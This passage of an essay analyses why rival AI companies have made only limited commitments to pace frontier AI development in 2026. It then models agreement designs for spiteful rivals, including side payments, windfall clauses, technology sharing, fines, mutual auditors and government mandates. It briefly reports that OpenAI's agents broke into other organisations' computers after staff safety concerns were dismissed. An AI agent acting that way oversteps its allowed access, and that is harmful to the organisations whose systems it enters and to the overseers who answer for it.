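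METR's visit began on 12 August, a month before Amodei promised to let evaluators in. The promise therefore seems to have extended something Anthropic was already doing, which made it a smaller concession.

Later evidence doesn't show a slowdown either. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the *time horizon* of public models was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it about ten times longer in a year. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Companies had begun work on many of these models before September, so a slowdown might take some months to appear in the data.

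The same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. He said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts more than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

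### Money and share offerings

If commercial pressure is the main obstacle, we would expect companies to accept the cheap parts of a safety plan and avoid the expensive ones, which is roughly what happened. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If a company of that size slowed down alone and its value fell by 5% as a result, it would lose $100 billion. Giving a few evaluators desks and laptops costs almost nothing by comparison.

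OpenAI's conduct on the day of the accord fits too. While Greg Brockman signed for the company in Washington, Altman was presenting many products, including a new personal assistant. Basu recounts that during Altman's speech, *The New York Times* revealed that senior people at OpenAI had dismissed staff's safety concerns months before the company's agents first broke into other organisations' computers.

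The delay to OpenAI's share offering is harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic had been racing to list since June, and Altman was now giving Amodei the chance to list first, which a leader concerned mainly with money or status should have disliked. But OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it could keep growing without a listing. And a month or two after its agents had hacked other companies was a poor time to sell shares to the public.

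Competition also limited what Anthropic let METR publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A selfish company would do this, and so might one that worried about safety, since openness between rivals can make a race more dangerous. Either way, OpenAI has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence for them.

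### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on competitors who agree to produce less. They could treat an agreement to delay better models the same way. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so companies have reason to worry about a lawsuit even if they are unlikely to lose.

Safety is not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In the 1970s, an American engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, reasoning that antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

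However, competitors may lawfully make the same decision separately, so the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit need evidence of an agreement, and four public statements on one day may not be enough. Altman's remark about private discussions could help them, but METR's finding could weaken their case, because subscribers can't easily claim to have lost much from a slowdown if at least one of the companies was speeding up.

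If antitrust law is the main obstacle to coordination, we would expect companies to make promises separately, avoid private deals about speed and ask the government for permission to do more. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their evaluators separately, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The law therefore probably affected the form of the commitments.

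Antitrust concerns are a weaker explanation for the content of the rivals' statements. No antitrust rule stops a company from slowing down by itself, and Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. Companies can also lobby together for a law that limits all of them, but Amodei released his legislative proposal under his name alone.

### The US government

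The government could have removed the legal obstacle by sponsoring an agreement on speed, but it showed little interest in one. On the day of the accord, Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI. The vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

If the government's attitude is what matters, any agreement it sponsors should be light, and companies should sign it whatever they think of each other. Both predictions held. Musk, Amodei and Brockman all signed, even though Amodei had said in 2020 that he couldn't work with Brockman. All three had reasons to stay on good terms with the president, so their signatures are better evidence of his influence than of their relations with each other.

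The government's attitude doesn't explain why no company went further by itself. On the night of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for Washington. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the endorsements were an election-season trick or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies. The dare would be a fair test of sincerity only if slowing down alone achieved something, and a company that does so may just hand the lead to a less careful one. When John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the staff petition, he suggested a middle course in which companies would start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

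### China

Amodei wrote that US companies' lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, limits how much democracies can slow down. If this explanation is right, American companies should refuse any slowdown larger than their lead but accept a smaller one.

Even a short lead over China leaves some room to slow down. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and both sides are moving at the same speed. If the Americans slow down by a quarter, they lose a quarter of a month of their lead each month, so the lead lasts two years. If they slow down by half, it lasts one year. This assumes that China doesn't speed up, for instance by copying American models, but competition with China probably can't by itself explain why there hasn't been even a small joint slowdown.

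Competition with China helps to explain why nobody wanted a full pause. Amodei thought that the easiest deal with China would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A deal to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. In November he praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might make a later agreement easier to check, though it wouldn't slow anyone down.

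### How would anyone measure speed?

Companies that wanted a speed limit would have to define one. Staff had warned in their July petition that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace AI deliberately. Musk, Altman and Hassabis gave no unit for measuring speed and no threshold in their short endorsements, and the accord's terms, as Rugaber and colleagues describe them, don't mention speed.

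METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the companies had agreed on a limit of 1.5 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would have exceeded it under the first estimate but not the second, and a suspicious rival would have used the first.

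Even a company and an evaluator it has invited in can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If the two can disagree about this after sharing private data, two companies that dislike each other could easily do so in good faith.

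If the lack of a common measure of speed is holding companies back, they should agree to steps they can verify without one, such as letting evaluators in, and put off the rest. This explanation fits what happened about as well as the one based on commercial pressure. Offering the companies a good measure of speed would distinguish the two, because they should accept a limit soon afterwards if measurement was the obstacle.

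### What is left for animus to explain

No leader publicly withheld credit from a rival, rejected an idea because of who proposed it or refused to sign alongside a rival, although strong animus would make all three likely. Altman praised Amodei's plan by name and copied its first step within days. The insults continued, though Altman said in October that he would still work with Musk.

Rivalry may even have helped a little. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to avoid losing staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. OpenAI's quick adoption of evaluators is consistent with this, though Altman may simply have agreed with the idea. The mechanism works best for practices that make a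 company more attractive, and going slower than everyone else may not do that.

The test is weakest for the agreements that matter most, because no one has publicly offered these leaders a verifiable limit on speed that the government permits and that would leave each company better off. We therefore don't know who would refuse one. Outsiders also don't know what the leaders said in the private discussions Altman mentioned. A leader who turned down a proposal there because it would help a rival could have blamed antitrust lawyers, investors or China.

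## What kinds of agreement can hold between hostile rivals?

A hostile leader will sign a safety agreement only if they gain enough from it compared with their rival, and will keep it only if cheating is unattractive even to someone who enjoys the harm it does. Several designs can meet both conditions when the spite weight (σ) is a moderate 0.5. Some make use of hostility, because a spiteful developer especially hates paying its rival a fine. But each design also gives a spiteful party a way to cause trouble. The figures involving σ are again new calculations.

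| Design | What it changes | How a spiteful party could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Side payments | How evenly the gains fall | Exaggerating its losses |
| Giving the prize away | The gap between winner and loser | Fighting over credit instead |
| Sharing technology | The laggard's reward for not racing | Taking the technology and racing in secret |
| Penalties | The cost of cheating | Accusing an innocent rival |
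| Outside verification | The chance of detection | Failing a test on purpose, if that stops the rival too |
| Mediators and staff negotiators | Who bargains, and what they reveal | Lying to them or overruling them |
| Simultaneous steps and shared credit | The status each side loses by agreeing | Claiming victory afterwards |
| Government mandates | The need for consent | Lobbying for rules that hurt the rival more |

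### An uneven deal and how to repair it

Suppose developers A and B both have σ = 0.5, and each gets 4 without an agreement.

| | A gets | B gets | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal deal | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Uneven deal | 5 | 9 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Uneven deal, and B pays A 2 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Uneven deal, and B accepts a delay that costs it 4 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

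Both developers sign the equal deal. A rejects the uneven deal, even though it leaves both better off and creates more in total, because at σ = 0.5 a developer wants to gain at least half as much as its rival, and A gains 1 while B gains 5.

A payment from B to A solves the problem. Each unit paid is worth 1.5 to A, because it also makes B a unit poorer. A payment of 1 therefore makes A indifferent, and B would pay up to 3. If B pays 2, both do better than under the equal deal.

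Paying a competitor to slow down would probably raise antitrust concerns, so the two companies may have to change the terms of their agreement instead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes several options from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One is to pause work on improving models while all computing power goes to serving customers, which should suit a developer with many customers. Another is to require that the models used for AI research lag behind the newest ones by, for example, nine months, which would hurt whoever has the best new model. Choosing between such rules, or combining them, can shift some of the gain from B to A.

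If nothing else works, B can accept an extra delay that benefits nobody. A will then sign, but the delay wastes 4 units that a payment would have preserved.

Side payments reward spite, since a selfish A would have signed the uneven deal without being paid. A therefore has a reason to exaggerate its hostility or its losses. B could limit this by paying only for costs that an outsider can check, such as the cost of A's safety testing.

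### Giving the prize away

A Windfall Clause is a developer's promise to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds it to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model.

The winner donates a share τ (tau) of the prize. Firms may not value donations as much as profits, so the model includes a "donation enmity", here called *w*. It is 0 if donating the money is as good as winning and keeping it, and 1 if donating it is as bad as a disaster. Winner and loser value the donated part equally, which leaves only the rest to fight over. The clause therefore reduces enmity from *e* to

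e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τw)

If e = 0.5, w = 0.2 and the winner donates half, enmity falls to about 0.28. If everyone also knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.72. If the winner donates everything, enmity falls to zero and the leader takes every precaution.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to donate its winnings when its rivals would have kept theirs. With two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, both gain from pledging the whole prize if *w* is at most about 0.4. The limit is higher when the race is more dangerous, because safety is then worth more to the firms. Firms can also sign once they know who is ahead. In the example above, the leader does best with a pledge of about 65%, which is just enough to make full safety worthwhile.

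The model does not separate spite from other causes of enmity, but we can add it. Suppose a developer in a winner-take-all race has σ = 0.5 and resents its rival's profits but not its rival's donations. Its enmity is 1.5 without a donation clause and 0.83 with a clause that makes the winner donate half (with w = 0.2).

A spiteful developer is also more willing to sign than a selfish one. When μ = 2 and developers sign before learning who is ahead, selfish developers will pledge the whole prize if *w* is below about 0.71, and spiteful developers will do so up to a higher value of *w*. The clause stops the rival from keeping the money, which partly compensates a spiteful developer for not keeping it either. Even a developer with σ = 1, which gains nothing from splitting a prize equally with its rival, would rather see the prize go to charity than race for it.

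But a winner can't donate the glory of finishing first, and giving away a fortune might add to that glory. A founder could also direct the money to a foundation named after them. The clause would therefore work better between hostile rivals if neither controlled the donations. The paper also warns that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. This will especially worry someone who already thinks their rival is a liar.

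### Paying a laggard in technology

A leader could instead offer a laggard some of its technology in return for not racing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, study this bargain between two states that want to be first to build transformative AI. It works as follows:

1. The laggard stops its own research.
2. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it shares an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same.
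3. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the race starts again.

The leader is then sure to finish first, while the laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is trying out new technology.

When ordinary advances are valuable and the stakes of finishing first are high, a bargain holds only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it holds if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share anything.

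Paying the laggard in cash can fail where sharing technology works. While the laggard does no research, the gap grows until the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard foresees this and would restart the race before then, so the leader has no reason to begin paying. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. This bargain can hold even if the laggard could do research in secret, provided that transformative AI is far off or that accidents are likely or severe.

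The draft's title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons and were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though about 40 could build them. Some studies found that civilian help makes a country more likely to seek a bomb, so technology-sharing may also strengthen a laggard that later decides to race.

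Spite makes the bargain harder. In the model, sharing a discovery moves half its value from the leader to the laggard. If the discovery is worth 1, a selfish leader loses 0.5 by sharing it, but a leader with spite of σ = 0.5 feels a loss of 0.75. With that much spite, both sides also care only half as much about preventing accidents that hurt them equally. The laggard must also accept that its rival will win, which might be intolerable to someone who cares mainly about status.

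Publishing everything would remove the lead altogether. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three developers in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the period lasts 18 months. If each publishes its findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, so they slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, and the period lasts 69 months. A spiteful developer could prevent this by holding back its best findings.

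### Pledges, penalties and rewards

In the evolutionary race model described earlier, unsafe development spreads at intermediate levels of risk even though safe development would leave everyone better off. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets safe developers respond to an opponent's previous move. They can slow down an unsafe opponent or speed up a safe one, but either response slows their own work. In practice, a developer might punish an unsafe rival by reporting its misconduct or reward a safe one by lending it staff.

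Punishment made developers act more safely even when it hurt the punisher as much as the target. Rewards did better than punishment only when they were large and helped the recipient much more than they hurt the giver. But punishment that hurt the target severely and the punisher only a little also discouraged risk-taking when the danger was so low that everyone gained from taking risks.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models an agreement in which only broken promises are punished. Before the race, each developer decides whether to pledge to be safe, and the pledge binds only if both make it. A developer that refuses can take risks without punishment, but an opponent that wanted the pledge will then usually take risks too.

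When the danger is low, most developers refuse the pledge and race. At the lower end of the intermediate range, developers that pledge, keep their word and punish cheats do best. Those that pledge and then cheat survive only if punishment harms the punisher too much relative to the harm it does to the cheat. The results are similar if an outside institution does the punishing.

Han and colleagues also cite experiments by Chen and Komorita (1994) and by Cherry and McEvoy (2013) in which commitments made people more cooperative. These experiments dealt with public goods and environmental agreements, so the results may not apply to personal enemies.

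To see how spite affects the necessary penalty, take the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, in which each developer gets 3 if both are careful, and a cheat gets 5 while its victim gets 0. Cheating gains 2 and costs the rival 3, so the fine must be at least

2 + 3σ

A fine of 2 is enough to deter a selfish developer from cheating, but deterring a spiteful developer with σ = 0.5 takes a fine of 3.5. If the fine goes to the rival instead of the government, 2.33 is enough to deter the spiteful developer, because it also dislikes enriching its rival. Compensation therefore deters hostile developers better than a fine of the same size paid to the government. But it also gives the recipient a reason to make false accusations, so neither developer should decide who is guilty.

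Rewards have the opposite problem, because hostile developers will hardly ever give them to each other. If a developer with σ = 0.5 spends 1 to give its rival 3, it feels a loss of 2.5, which is the 1 it spent plus half of its rival's gain. Any rewards will therefore have to come from outsiders.

### Letting outsiders check

A fine deters cheating only if the cheater is likely enough to be caught. If the fine is 5 and goes to a third party, a selfish developer will be careful when its chance of being caught is at least 40%. For a developer with σ = 0.5, the chance must be at least 70%. Outside inspectors can raise the chance of detection without either side having to trust the other.

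In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out that at most AI companies, outsiders can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They suggest that companies first publish who has the authority to stop a project, then sign contracts that give an outsider this power, with laws coming later.

Companies' promises to pause AI development are mostly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on whether they would pause development if their safety measures were insufficient. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less.

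Companies could also each sign a contract with a shared auditor. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a "mutual auditor" who tests every company's models for dangerous capabilities. Each company promises to pause certain work if its model fails or if the auditor reports that another company's model has failed.

If both developers must pause when either one fails, a spiteful laggard could fail on purpose. Suppose a month's pause lowers the laggard's payoff by 1 and the leader's by 3. With a spite weight of σ = 0.5, the laggard values the pause at −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so it gains by failing. If the developer that fails has to pause for twice as long as the other, that value falls to −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, and the laggard no longer has an incentive to fail.

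The auditor also has to decide what to tell the rivals about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing capabilities can make a race more dangerous, so the auditor could report only whether each company is keeping the rules. That would also avoid giving a hostile laggard a target.

### Who negotiates, and who gets the credit

In the uneven deal above, A needs a payment of at least 1 and B would pay up to 3. Neither wants to reveal its limit, because the other would take advantage. A mediator can ask each side for its limit in private and, if the limits are compatible, propose a payment of 2. The two sides then avoid a series of insulting offers, which could make each think the other more spiteful.

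The mediator doesn't make either side less spiteful, and A could still lie about its limit. *Conditional Recall* (2025) also warns that mediators may act in their own interests. Ari Patrinos's work between the rival genome projects suggests that mediation can still succeed, but we don't know how many similar attempts failed.

Staff negotiators may be less hostile than their bosses. A negotiator with σ = 0.1 would accept the uneven deal without any payment, because A's gain of 1 is more than a tenth of B's gain of 5. This helps only if the chief executive has given the negotiator authority in advance or the board can approve the deal. If the chief executive can veto the deal, it still has to satisfy them.

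Rivals also have to decide who moves first. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who made an unsafe choice in the first round were more likely to make unsafe choices later, so a safe start may matter a lot. The experiment had no pledge or referee. A useful test of these remedies would add either one and pair some players with personal rivals.

Hostile rivals can avoid the need for either side to move first by signing an agreement that takes effect only when the last signature arrives. They can also divide a large concession into small steps, so that a betrayal at any one step does little harm. The schedule should not have a known final step, because neither side has anything to lose by cheating at the end, and so each has a reason to cheat just before the other does.

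Whether a status-conscious leader signs an agreement can depend on who gets the credit. Suppose a plan benefits A and B by 1 each, and public credit for it is worth another 2. If B gets all the credit, B gains 3 and A gains 1. At σ = 0.5, A subtracts half of B's gain from its own, so it values the plan at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and refuses. If they share the credit equally, each gains 2 and values the plan at 1, so both sign. If a scientist or a government gets the credit, each gains 1 and values the plan at 0.5, so both still sign. Giving the credit to an outsider also makes it harder for either leader to claim victory later.

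### Signing or punishing out of spite

A spiteful developer may sign an agreement to hold back its rival. Suppose a cap on training runs would reduce A's payoff by 1 and B's by 4, because A is short of chips and had planned only small runs. Even if the cap did nothing for safety, A would value it at −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1 when σ = 0.5. B would refuse if it understood this, so the plan works only if A knows something that B does not. A might also sign intending to cheat, like some of the developers in Han and colleagues' model.

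B can protect itself by insisting on an expiry date, a right to leave if A cheats, and inspectors at both companies before the cap takes effect. It can also test A's motives by proposing an exemption that would help B without hurting A or making anyone less safe, since A would have reason to object only if it wanted to hold B back.

Spite can also make punishment excessive. In the antisocial punishment experiments described earlier, people paid one token to take three from someone else. On those terms, anyone with σ above a third gains from punishing, whatever the other person has done. Spite therefore makes threats more credible, since a selfish developer might not carry out a punishment that lowers its own payoff. But it also gives a developer a reason to treat a late report or an honest mistake as cheating. If its rival retaliates on the same terms, each loses a total of 4, and the agreement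 may collapse over something trivial.

The best remedy is probably to let a third party decide on the punishment and to cap it at what is needed to deter violations. The accused should also have a chance to prove its innocence, as members of the Sugar Institute did, and a developer that has paid its fine should be able to rejoin the agreement. Many models assume that one violation ends cooperation forever, which makes the threat as strong as possible but would give a spiteful party an easy way to wreck a real agreement.

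### Taking the decision away from the rivals

A government mandate does not need the rivals' consent, so it could impose even the uneven deal that A rejects. It also avoids the main legal problem, because companies that pause to comply with a law do not violate antitrust law.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing developers have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a common rule on how much computing power goes into research reduces this to 6%. If the rule may delay them by at most 12 months, the risk is still 47%. A voluntary pledge to follow the same rule would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. Requiring each developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, without limiting speed, reduces the risk only to about 54%, because they respond by racing faster. The exact figures depend heavily on the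 model's assumptions, including the 75%, which comes from an AI Futures Project scenario.

By early December 2026, the US government had mostly relied on voluntary measures. Newsday reported that an executive order in June allowed the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if developers agreed. The same month, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, included sections on independent audits and whistleblower protection. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make September's voluntary accord binding.

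Spite can still do harm under a mandate. A company with σ = 0.5 would lobby for a rule that lowered its own payoff by 1 and its rival's by more than 2, and it would take a larger fine to make it comply than to make a selfish company comply. But hostile companies may also help with enforcement. A company that wants its rival punished will report violations that a friendly one might overlook, and under a mandate it does not choose the penalty.
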